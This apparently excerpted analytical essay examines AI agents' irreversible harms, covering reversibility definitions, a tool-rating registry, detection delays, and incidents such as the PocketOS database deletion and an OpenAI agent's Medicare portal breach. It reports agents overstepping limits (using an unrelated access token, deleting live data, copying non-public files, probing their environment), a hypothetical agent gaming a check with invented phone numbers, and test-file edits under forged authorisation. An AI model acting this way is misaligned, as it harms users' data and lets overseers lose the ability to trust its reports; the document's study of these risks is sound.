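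Newer models have done better on a narrower test. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven software repairs that they could not complete without editing a protected test file. In 202 valid single-agent runs, the models edited the file three times, all among the 52 runs in which a forged message claimed that someone had authorised the change. GPT-5.6 Sol made two of the edits after accepting the claim, which looks more like an error about permission than gaming. Gemini made the third and undid it on its next turn.

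This contrasts sharply with the breach, in which GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Zhang's samples are small, with as few as two runs in some conditions, but differences in the setup probably explain part of the contrast. Her agents had at most 50 turns, and their instructions allowed them to stop or ask a human for help. Many of the ExploitGym agents ran for days. OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked on those tasks, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and end up on the message board.

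## What makes an action irreversible

Premise 2 is that agents do some harm that nobody can undo. A definition of irreversibility has to cover the means of recovery as well as the command, so the premise can't be tested just by classifying deletion as permanent and reading as safe. Lemkin's agent ran a command that deleted live data, but he had his contacts back within about two days. The same command could have caused permanent data loss for a customer whose platform kept no checkpoints.

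Automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions for reaching a goal, has an exact definition of this kind. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, treat a state of the world as the set of facts that are true in it. Write $a[s]$ for the state that follows when someone takes action $a$ in state $s$. The action is uniformly reversible over a set of states $S$ if a single sequence of available actions, $\pi$, always leads back:

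$$\pi[a[s]] = s \quad \text{for every } s \in S \text{ in which } a \text{ is possible.}$$

A simple example has one fact, $f$, and two actions, one that deletes $f$ and one that adds it. Deleting $f$ is reversible because adding it again restores the earlier state. If no one can add $f$ back, the deletion is irreversible.

Adding $f$ is less simple. The result is the same whether or not $f$ was already true, so it doesn't show which state the agent started from, and no fixed sequence of actions can lead back to both. Emptying a database table has the same problem on a larger scale, since any number of different tables turn into the same empty one. Restoring the old contents requires a record of them from somewhere else.

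An action can also be irreversible in practice because undoing it costs too much. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) assign a cost to each action and ask whether an agent can return to its earlier state within a budget. In their example of a shopping agent, removing an item from the basket costs one unit. Getting from a placed order back to a full basket costs three if the item hasn't shipped, because the agent has to cancel the order, search again and add the item again. Once the item has shipped, the agent must return it, which raises the cost to 12. Even 12 is a best case, because the item may become unavailable before the agent has added it again. The agent may have to search and try any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit. A user with a budget of ten units would have to treat the order as final once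 it shipped.

### Restoration, compensation and the agent's own state

In that model, returning the parcel restores the affected state to what it was before the action, but only because the model leaves out the wasted week and the shop's record of a return. In ordinary life, a return is closer to compensation, which makes up for the action without restoring the earlier state. An action is irreversible if the people concerned can neither restore the earlier state nor adequately compensate for the action with the means available in that deployment. People may disagree about what counts as adequate. For example, a firm may think a voucher makes up for a lost order history, while the customer may not.

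Compensation is an old idea in database research. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting very long transactions into series of smaller ones so that they would not hold up shorter transactions. If a series could not finish, compensating transactions would amend the part already done. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that a compensating transaction undoes effects "in a semantic manner", and that the result may differ from the state that would have existed if the original had never run. The aim is to leave other people's later transactions intact. For example, a bank that has credited the wrong account makes a second entry to take the money back out, because restoring yesterday's balances would erase every other customer's payments since then.

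*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies these distinctions to AI agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task. It separates actions that change nothing in the world, such as reading a file, from those that are reversible, compensable or irreversible. An agent can cancel a ticket it has booked for a fee, or send a correction after a mistaken email. The paper treats a settled payment as irreversible.

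They also separate the agent's state from the state of the world. The agent's state is its context, everything it has read, written and concluded during the task, and software can always restore it to an earlier point. Software can undo only some of the agent's changes to the world, so, as they put it, a better planner cannot unsend a delivered email. Retraining cannot reverse those changes either, because it changes only the agent.

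Rolling back the agent alone can cause new harm. If developers restore its context to a point before it sent an email, the agent has no record of the email and may send it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and commitments between tasks, lists such duplicated effects among the failures that follow a restart. Only 27 of the 435 works it coded have any rollback mechanism.

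Zhai and colleagues tested ways of handling a user's change of mind on event planning, travel and publishing tasks. One agent went back only to the first step that conflicted with the new wishes, while another compensated for everything and started again. Both did about equally well, but the first discarded an average of 0.8 finished steps per run and the second 11.4. However, the tools were simulated, and the researchers had assigned each tool's class in advance, which is the hard part in practice. Their examples include deletion both as the exact inverse of creating a file and as the irreversible loss of unique data without a backup.

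### One DELETE command on four systems

Suppose the ordering firm's agent runs `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'pending';`, which removes every order the firm has not yet shipped. If the database is a disposable development copy, an engineer can restore the orders within minutes by rerunning the set-up script.

If an agent deletes customer orders from a live database, the firm may have point-in-time recovery, which keeps a history of changes for a limited period, such as seven days. Engineers can then rebuild the database as it stood at any moment in that period. If the agent deleted the orders at 14:03, they rebuild the database as it stood at 14:02. They should do this in a separate database and copy only the missing orders across, because restoring the whole live database to 14:02 would also remove every order placed since.

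A firm without such a history may have only a mirror, a second database that copies each change within a second or so. A mirror protects well against a broken disk, but here it copies the deletion too, so the orders are lost from both databases. The firm might reconstruct some of them from invoices and its payment company's records, but this would be slow, and some orders would probably never be recovered.

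Finally, suppose the firm has point-in-time recovery, but whenever a pending order disappears, its software emails the customer to say the shop has cancelled it. The engineers restore the table exactly, but by then several thousand people have read the email and some have bought the goods elsewhere. The firm can compensate them with an apology and a discount. If the messages had still been in a queue, the engineers could have removed them. For this reason, the software described in *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds back an agent's messages until a block of work is complete, and discards them if the work fails.

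An undo button that restored the table would be misleading in this case. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an interface for supervising agents that work in ordinary applications. Its rollback window marks every effect that it cannot automatically compensate for.

### Who is able to restore the data

In April 2026, an AI coding agent used by PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, found an access token on a developer's machine. The agent used it to delete the volume, a kind of virtual disk, that held the live database at the hosting company Railway. According to Railway's account, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made from the website's dashboard. The same deletion through the API, the interface for programs, took effect at once, and the backups also disappeared from the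 customer's view.

PocketOS began rebuilding its data by hand, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026). Railway then recovered the database, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported. Railway probably used the offsite copies it keeps in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour delay for deletions through the API as well. A customer could then undo the same request that had destroyed the database in April.

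Earlier in April, another customer had asked on Railway's support forum for help with a deleted volume (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. If the disaster copies covered that volume too, the answer was wrong in the same way as the Replit agent's claim about rollback.

In February 2026, a coding agent deleted the database behind Alexey Grigorev's online course platform, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The agent was working with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems according to a stored list of what exists. It loaded an old list that included the live platform, then ran `terraform destroy`, which also deleted every automatic snapshot that Grigorev could see. Staff at Amazon's cloud service found one that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev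 could not have recovered the data alone, and he had to buy a more expensive support plan to get help quickly.

### Three requirements and five classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, have built a rating system around such differences, which an agent platform can use to decide when to ask a person for approval. In their scheme, exact restoration has three requirements:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
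2. The principal, meaning the person or program whose powers are under assessment, can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The mirrored database fails the first requirement, Grigorev's case fails the second, and the cancellation emails fail the third. The same event can meet the second requirement for one actor but not for another. Lemkin could press the rollback button himself, but an agent without access to it would have needed him to do it.

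The scheme then has five classes. The examples are ratings from Waghmare and Sufi's registry of tools. Two involve Git, software that programmers use to record successive versions of their files.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example from the registry |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | A record of the earlier state, the power to write it back, and no outside observer | Saving a new version in Git |
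| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or effort without a clear limit | Clearing Git's list of changes waiting to be saved |
| R4, irreversible | No remedy, as with a disclosure or the destruction of the only copy | Running a command that writes to a database |

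An agent would normally send a DELETE command through the last of these tools, so the default rating would be R4 on all four of the ordering firm's systems. The default is deliberately strict and reflects the broadest action a tool allows. Tools that the software doesn't recognise also get R4. A firm may lower the rating for its own system if it records a reason. If the reason is a backup, the firm must also confirm that the backup exists before the agent acts. A firm may not lower the rating of a disclosure.

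Grigorev's deletion would be R3, because recovery needed other people. It was still reversible by the definition above, since Amazon's support desk was among the means available to him. But R3 is a poor basis for confidence that an action can be undone, because neither Grigorev nor PocketOS knew beforehand that the provider had a usable copy.

The cancellation emails are harder to classify. An action whose purpose is to send something to outsiders is rated R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. If the notification is a side effect of changing a record, the rating under the current rules depends only on whether the record is recoverable. On that reading, a deletion that sent thousands of false cancellations could count as R1 if the firm had a good backup. Waghmare and Sufi accept that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

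Most tasks combine several actions, and one irreversible action can make the whole task irreversible. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety check that looks for a way to undo each proposed action. The check scores a sequence by its least reversible step, so a single irreversible step brings the score to zero. The paper calls the undo sequence that the check finds a hypothesis, because nobody has run it yet.

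### Ratings for 536 tools

The registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Waghmare and Sufi put 333 of the tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, the irreversible rating. The R4 tools make up 57% of the 203 tools that change something. The share of agents' actual changes that are irreversible can differ from this figure, because the ratings describe a tool's worst case and an agent may use a powerful tool mostly for small, recoverable jobs. The ratings are also draft judgments, which the researchers produced with AI assistance, and the paper is a preprint, like *Revisable by Design*.

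Sufi later reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Two tools stayed unrated for lack of evidence. Of the other 148, 75 ratings matched the registry, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. A match rate of 51% is weak, especially when the reviewer is a co-author. But this figure exaggerates the disagreement across the whole registry, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool, whose ratings matched least often. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would give a match rate of about 74%, largely because read-only tools are common and easy to rate.

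Sufi kept 30 of the 34 R4 tools in that class, but only one of the 31 tools that the registry rates R1, or restorable, kept its rating, and five moved to R4. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who would have to repair it. The review gives premise 2 a little support because it mostly cast doubt on claims that an action was safe. But one AI-assisted reviewer cannot establish how many tools are irreversible, and a second reviewer might rate them differently.

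### What a restored snapshot can erase

Waghmare and Sufi also tested specific ways of undoing an action, using small files and databases made for the purpose. These results are more reliable than the ratings and contradict some of them.

The database-writing tool was rated R4, but its changes could be reversed under the right conditions. The database's rollback command could not undo a change once it had been committed, but the researchers had saved the old values beforehand and restored them with a second update. Saving a version in Git, rated R1, was less safe than its rating implied. The documented undo command usually worked, but if the programmer was partway through merging two branches, it lost the markers that record the unfinished merge. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored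 an unsaved draft from a rich-text editor.

The most useful experiment tests whether an agent's mistake can be undone after other people have done more work. An agent edits a file, and in some versions a colleague then edits it too. The simplest repair is to restore a snapshot, a complete copy from before the agent's edit. This worked on all four test files when nobody had edited them since, but when a colleague had changed a different paragraph, restoring the snapshot erased the colleague's work in all four.

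A more cautious method restores the snapshot only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. The experiment also included a three-way merge, which compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file to remove only the agent's changes. It kept the colleague's paragraph in all four files. When the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, it left the file alone because no rule could determine which words to keep.

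Git's undo command can remove the wrong person's work. It removes the most recent version from the history, so if a colleague has saved a version after the agent, it removes the colleague's version and leaves the agent's in place. In the tests, the colleague's file was still on the disk afterward.

A database can lose later work and still pass a before-and-after comparison. In another test, an agent creates a table, a user adds a row to it, and someone then undoes the agent's action by deleting the table. The database now matches its original state exactly, and the user's row is gone. The planning definition has no place for that row, because it assumes that nothing happens between the action and the repair. If $w$ is the change that somebody else makes in the meantime, a good repair should satisfy

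$$\pi[w[a[s]]] = w[s],$$

which means that it removes the agent's change and keeps the other person's. The three-way merge achieved this for separate paragraphs. For the new table it is impossible, because the row cannot exist without the table that the agent created. Somebody has to decide whether the row is worth keeping.

These tests were small, and the later edit always finished before the repair began. A busy production database keeps receiving changes during a repair, so real repairs should, if anything, be harder.

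The longer someone waits to roll back, the more new work the rollback erases. Lemkin was building alone and used Replit's rollback soon after the deletion, so he had little new work to lose. But a shop with live customers takes new orders every hour, and a late rollback would erase them.

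## Detection delay and the time left to recover

Delay can also remove the means of repair, because most systems keep old copies of their data for only a limited time. Premise 3 is that people often discover harm too late to recover from it. Testing this premise means comparing the detection delay with the recovery window. The detection delay is the time from the harmful action until someone able to respond learns of it. The recovery window is the time after the action during which people can still undo its effects.

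### The condition for recovery

Let $D$ be the detection delay and $R$ the response time, which runs from the discovery until somebody has secured a usable copy of the old data. If that copy lasts for a time $W$ after the action, the owner can recover the data when

$$\text{a copy survives the action} \quad \text{and} \quad D + R < W.$$

An engineer secures a copy by moving it somewhere it won't expire, and the rest of the repair can then take weeks without endangering it. Most systems have several copies that last for different periods, and only one needs to meet the condition. But if a single command can delete every copy, $W$ is zero and even instant detection comes too late.

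Suppose the ordering firm asks an agent to fill in the missing phone numbers in its customer records, and scores the work by how many records pass a format check. On day 1 the agent fills the gaps with invented numbers. It also replaces several hundred real numbers, mostly foreign ones that the check had rejected. Every record now passes. On day 9 an employee calls a sample of customers, reaches strangers and reports the problem. An engineer starts work on it on day 10.

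Here $D$ is eight days and $R$ is one day, so the firm needs to keep more than nine days of history. If it keeps seven days, the oldest state the engineer can rebuild on day 10 is day 3's, which already contains the invented numbers. If it keeps 28 days, the clean records will remain available for another 19 days.

With the longer history, the engineer can recover the old numbers, but returning the whole database to day 1 would erase about 1,800 orders, because the firm has kept taking 200 a day. She can avoid this with a three-way merge of the live database and two rebuilt copies, one from just before the agent's run and one from just after it. She restores an old number only where the live record still contains the number the agent made up, so a customer who corrected his own number on day 5 keeps the correction.

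If she doesn't know when the agent ran, she can rebuild the database as it stood in the middle of the 28 days, check whether the numbers are real, and repeat with the half that contains the change. Five rebuilds are enough to find the day, since $2^5 = 32$ is more than 28, but each may take hours on a large database.

### Loud and quiet damage

People notice some damage at once because something they need is missing. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. He returned from lunch to find a message from Claude reporting that it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for the autumn and a year of class notes. He recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

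Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to tidy his wife's computer, and it deleted a folder containing 15 years of her photographs. The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’* reports that the agent had used the command line, so the files weren't in the trash. His wife had no local backup, and Apple's iCloud had already copied the new folder structure. Apple's support staff pointed him to a feature that keeps removed files for 30 days, and he watched tens of thousands of them load. He had almost the whole 30 days left because the agent had told him about its mistake. Without that message, the 30 days could easily have passed before anyone noticed, since a family might open a folder of old photographs only once or twice a year.

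Quick discovery did not help a developer whose agent deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. He had asked Claude Code to repair some software for analysing stock options and to work only on copies. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains that the test copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that point to another place on the disk. The agent's clean-up followed them to the real files and deleted those too, along with the stored Git history. The agent told him straight away, but he had no proper copy on another machine, as he admitted in a Reddit post quoted in TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. That post is the only source for the story and has since disappeared from Reddit.

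Quiet damage doesn't stop the software from running. An invented phone number looks like a real one, and the table still has the right number of rows. The fake contacts in Lemkin's app were an example. To find such damage, somebody has to compare the records with an independent source, such as a paper invoice or a call to the customer.

Undetected damage can also build up. If an agent alters a few records every night and the firm finds out on day 40, a 28-day version history reaches back only to day 12. The firm can restore the records altered since then, but it has no clean version of those altered earlier.

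Even a complete deletion can go unnoticed if nobody looks at the data for a few days. In Libre Solutions Network's *Please Stand By*, the owner of a small video site describes accidentally wiping its database during an upgrade that took several days. The site kept running, and by the time the owner noticed that the database was empty, the regular backup had replaced the last good copy with the new, empty one. The videos survived elsewhere. No AI agent was involved, but the result would have been the same if an agent had wiped the database.

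That owner is the only person in these cases who noticed too late. Lemkin, Baude, Davidov and the developer all learned of the damage within about a day, and the developer lost his files because no copy survived. So the best-known deletions by agents give premise 3 little support. But they are a poor sample, because undetected damage doesn't reach the news, and a firm that finds false records after a year may not be able to tell where they came from. A fair estimate would require firms to audit a random sample of the records their agents had edited.

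### How gaming lengthens the delay

An owner learns of harm from whichever working signal comes first. If signal $i$ would reveal the harm after a time $d_i$, then

$$D = \min(d_1, d_2, \ldots, d_n).$$

The firm could have learned of the problem with the phone numbers from an automatic check within seconds, the agent's report an hour later, the calls on day 9, or perhaps a customer survey on day 60. An honest agent would have left the unknown numbers blank and listed them in its report, so the firm would have known within the hour. By gaming the check, the agent made the two quickest signals useless and increased the delay to eight days. If the employee had read only the agent's summary on day 9, the firm would have had to wait for the survey, by which time the 28-day history would have expired.

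Developers usually score an agent's work using signals available soon after the task ends, such as tests, the agent's own report and a reviewer's first impression, so gaming tends to corrupt those signals. An agent has less reason to interfere with a bank statement or a complaint that arrives a month later, since neither affects its score. If developers trained agents on complaints and contract renewals, as the optimistic claim proposes, these slower signals would become part of the score, and Greenblatt's worry about agents that learn to avoid getting caught would apply to these signals too.

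A firm needs to keep its history for longer than it takes to receive the first signal that the agent cannot influence and then respond to it.

Gaming a check can sometimes shorten the detection delay. If an agent edits a protected test file to hide a problem, software can detect the edit within seconds, and people find the problem sooner. But this works only when the agent tampers with the check. The agent that invented phone numbers never changed the format check, because made-up numbers in the right format passed it.

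It clearly helps when an agent reports its mistakes honestly. Abdelwahab, who works for the hosting company Railway, writes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. But the agents that deleted Baude's notes and the developer's files stopped and reported what they had done.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, the car rental software company that lost its live database at Railway, detected the deletion within minutes, but the response took about two days. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described it on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

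The agent was running in the code editor Cursor, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, it found that its login details didn't match the ones the system expected. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, which deleted the live database within nine seconds. The request also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

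When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is no more reliable than the Replit agent's confession, though it fits the sequence of events. The deletion looks like both error and overreach, since the agent was apparently wrong about the volume and used a token that nobody had given it for this job. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent was trying to raise a score, so the PocketOS case doesn't support premise 1.

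Crane and Railway disagree about whether every Railway token has full powers. Crane writes that they all do, whereas Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one that works only in a single project or environment. They agree that this token had far more access than the job required, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's website made such a token the easiest kind to create. A token limited to staging should have stopped the request. But the narrower tokens he describes are mostly restricted by where they work, and he doesn't mention one that can only manage domains.

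Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes in a public message on X. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, so he restored that. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it had anything newer.

### How much PocketOS got back, and when

Published accounts conflict. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* also reports a 30-hour outage and says months of data were lost. Computing relied on Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery, and the OECD's summary closely matches that post.

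Crane posted on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates his message Monday, probably because of time zones. Abdelwahab confirmed a few days later that the customer was back "with all their data". According to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), Crane and Cooper agree that Railway needed only 30 minutes, but Cooper counts from when he and Crane were in contact.

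The data therefore came back about two days after the deletion. The half-hour covers only the last step, not the time Crane spent waiting for an answer. Crane later said that Cooper stepped in as soon as he found out, but this seems inconsistent with Crane's first post, which quotes a reply from Cooper to the original alert.

The "30-hour outage" appears to be a misreading. Crane had been waiting roughly 30 hours when he wrote, and by then his customers were working again from the old backup, with three months of records missing.

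Railway probably recovered all or nearly all of the data. Crane had publicly attacked Railway the day before and had contacted lawyers, so he had strong reasons to complain about any gaps, but he mentioned none when he announced the recovery. Neither his message nor Railway's statement gives the age of the copy that Railway used, so a few of the last entries before the deletion could still be missing.

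Crane's first post drew more than 6.8 million views, which may have sped up the response. The customer in *Postgress volume lost*, whose volume disappeared eleven days before Crane's, was told only that the deletion was permanent. After Railway explained how it had rescued PocketOS, a customer posting as docrocket-mad in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* asked for the same search of the disaster backups to recover the database of a children's science education business. The customer had to ask the staff to pass the case to engineers instead of closing it. For customers like these, $R$ depends partly on whether they know what to ask for.

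Railway's new 48-hour delay on deletions would have been ample for Crane, who noticed the deletion within minutes. It would be less useful for a database that nobody opens at weekends. If an agent deleted a payroll database at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the delay would end at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before staff discovered the loss on Monday morning.

### The Swedish television edit

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* because an AI agent had reportedly deleted the finished edit of the whole season. The backup system had also failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The raw footage survived, so the production company, Mastiff, has to edit the season again, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to some time in 2027. The newspaper Aftonbladet, which broke the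 story, estimated that several hundred days of work were lost, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

Nobody has confirmed that an AI agent was responsible, and TV4 denies it. Aftonbladet's unnamed sources said that Mastiff had given an agent access to the server and that the agent erased the season. TV4 first said that there had been a "technical breakdown" and that it did not know of any AI involvement (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

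TV4's position became firmer during 14 October, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that no independently acting AI agent was involved and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. At about three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found a human error at Mastiff, not an AI fault. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, Lindqvist had not entirely ruled out AI. Priestley (2026) reported the broadcaster's denial on 19 October in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

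TV4 commissioned the show, so its account is not neutral, and "human error" could describe an employee giving an agent too much access. But the claim about an agent comes from anonymous sources, and no published log or named witness supports it. The case should not count as damage by an AI agent unless better evidence appears. Some later articles still list it as such, including the Tom's Hardware article about Baude's syllabus, though that one says "reportedly".

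The failed backup is better established than the cause of the deletion, and it explains why the loss was so expensive. Without a usable copy of the edit, how quickly Mastiff noticed the deletion made little difference. With a working copy on another system, the company could probably have kept its November premiere, whoever or whatever had deleted the files. The second edit will compensate for the loss but not restore the original, since the editors will be making a new version from the same footage.

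### Downtime and harm to customers

The condition for recovery applies only to data. Restoring the data does not undo the harm customers suffer while it is missing. For example, 775 customers of Atlassian, which sells project management software, lost access to their products on 5 April 2022 in an outage that did not involve AI. The company restored the first of them on 8 April and the last on 18 April, so some businesses went without the software for up to two weeks.

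Much of the harm at PocketOS came on the Saturday, when people arrived to collect their cars and the rental businesses had no record of them because every booking from the previous three months was missing. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. His newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. He expected the billing problem to take weeks to fix.

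The recovery on Sunday presumably made most of that remaining work unnecessary, but the rental businesses had already worked through Saturday without the missing records. Somebody probably also had to merge the recovered records with any bookings the businesses had entered in the old backup over the weekend, though this was a smaller job. PocketOS could compensate its customers with a refund or a free month. The travellers who waited at the counters were not its customers, so any compensation for them would have to come from the rental businesses.

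A longer history gives the owner more time to find a clean copy, but it does not reduce this kind of harm, because customers still go without correct data until somebody notices the problem and finishes the repair. The firm with the 28-day history can recover its phone numbers, but its delivery drivers will have been calling wrong numbers for at least nine days.

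## Leaked credentials and spent funds

A backup can restore data that an agent has deleted or altered, but it can't undo the leak of a secret, because somebody else still has the secret. A backup can't recover spent money either. If a firm restores its accounts to the day before a payment, its bank balance stays the same and its ledger no longer matches it.

### What revoking a key can stop

Programs identify themselves to one another with credentials such as passwords and access keys. An access key is a long string of characters that works like a password for a program. When a key leaks, its owner can revoke it, which stops it from working, and create a new one.

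Suppose the ordering firm's agent needs help with a fault and posts an error log on a public forum at 9:00. The log contains the key to the customer database. At 9:10 a stranger uses the key to download the customer list and finds the password for the firm's email service in another table. An engineer revokes the key at 10:30. The stranger can no longer open the database, but still has the customer list and can send email in the firm's name until the firm realises that the email password has also leaked and changes it.

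*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of keys exposed in web applications, recommends replacing exposed keys before any other repair. The owner has to replace them in the test and live systems at the same time, because the systems may share a key. The study adds that replacing a key doesn't show whether anyone abused it. To find out, the owner has to search the access logs for signs such as heavy use, activity at odd hours or connections from unexpected places. After three months, those logs may have expired.

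The condition for recovering data was $D + R < W$, where $D$ is the detection delay, $R$ the response time and $W$ the life of the last good copy. A leaked key has a similar condition. Let $T$ be the time from the leak until a stranger first uses the key, and let $R$ now run until the owner has revoked it. Revocation prevents all misuse when

$$D + R < T.$$

A firm can lengthen $W$ by paying for more storage, but $T$ depends mostly on how hard strangers are looking for leaked credentials. However, revoking a key late still stops any further use of it, whereas an owner who misses the deadline for a backup loses the data. Leaked medical records and trade secrets can't be revoked at all.

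### Minutes to find a key, years to revoke it

Several people have measured $T$ by leaking keys on purpose. For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put working keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in 75 private repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It then made each repository public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The first use of a key came after six minutes, and most first visits came at around eight minutes. Of the 139 recorded uses, 38 came after the repository was private again, since hiding it did not help once somebody had the key.

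Most of these strangers did very little. One operation accounted for 126 of the uses, and it only checked that the keys still worked. Only one visitor went further, listing the machines and databases behind the keys from two repositories. But the keys were bait, and visitors might have done more if they had found something valuable. GitHub's scanner reported every leaked key to AWS, but AWS didn't remove the key's most dangerous permissions until 4.5 to 9 hours after the leak. Codatus plans to sell a tool that warns of such leaks, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming, but the six-minute figure agrees with earlier tests.

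How quickly attackers use a leaked key depends heavily on where it leaks. In a test described in Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024), attackers used keys left on GitHub and Docker Hub, a library of packaged software, within minutes. They took several hours on the text-sharing site Pastebin, and between one and five days on Reddit and Stack Overflow. Pack (2024), in *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?*, got the first alert for a key on GitHub within minutes, while nobody tested a key in the code of a shopping website for three days. He warns that his sample is too small to show that others would have a few days to respond, and that somebody may have collected the website key long before testing it.

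An engineer who responds within an hour could therefore act before most strangers do if the key leaked on Reddit, but after them if it leaked on GitHub. Many owners take far longer than an hour. GitGuardian (2026), which sells software for finding leaked keys, retested keys that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64% of them still worked in January 2026, compared with nearly 70% a year earlier. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) tracked exposed keys through archived copies of websites and found that they stayed public for an average of 12 months. Only about 10% disappeared in the first month. Some owners presumably don't know about the leak, and others may put off revoking a key because every program that uses it will stop working until someone installs the new one.

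It is less clear how much agents add to the problem. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.6 million new secrets in code that people published on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before, and found leaks twice as common in AI-assisted contributions. Those contributions include ones where a programmer accepted only a few suggested lines, so the comparison doesn't measure how often agents leak secrets. Beginners may also rely on AI more and know less about handling keys, which could explain some of the difference.

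Agents have leaked at least one access key. Fortune reported in September 2026 that an outside researcher had linked OpenAI's agents to traffic that left queries about FBI crime data and one user's access key in a public log at Vanderbilt University. The agents had requested the same campus news page tens of thousands of times. Anyone who read the log could have copied the key, and its owner had no obvious reason to check there.

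### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent copied non-public files from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got into the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States).

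OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done in training, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address the public uses to report security problems. Staff first saw the message the following afternoon, during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The public heard about it on 24 September.

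The detection delay depends on who needed to respond. OpenAI, which could stop the agent, took 53 days to learn what it had done. Only Services Australia could repair the portal, and it learned of the problem after 84 days. The weakness was still there when staff checked in September, so anyone else who found it during those twelve weeks could have used it. The 30 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email are the hardest part of the delay to excuse, because OpenAI already knew what its agent had done.

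The files were fairly harmless. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the defence minister said the portal held aggregated figures on healthcare use, with no medical histories or bank details. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, or deleted anything. OpenAI was reviewing its own agent, but its findings fit the government's description of the portal's contents.

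If the portal had held patients' histories, the same delay would have been much worse, though even a warning on 19 June would not have undone the copying. Earlier notice would have let Services Australia close the portal to others and warn the patients. Having a known company as the intruder would also have helped, because OpenAI could have deleted its copy sooner.

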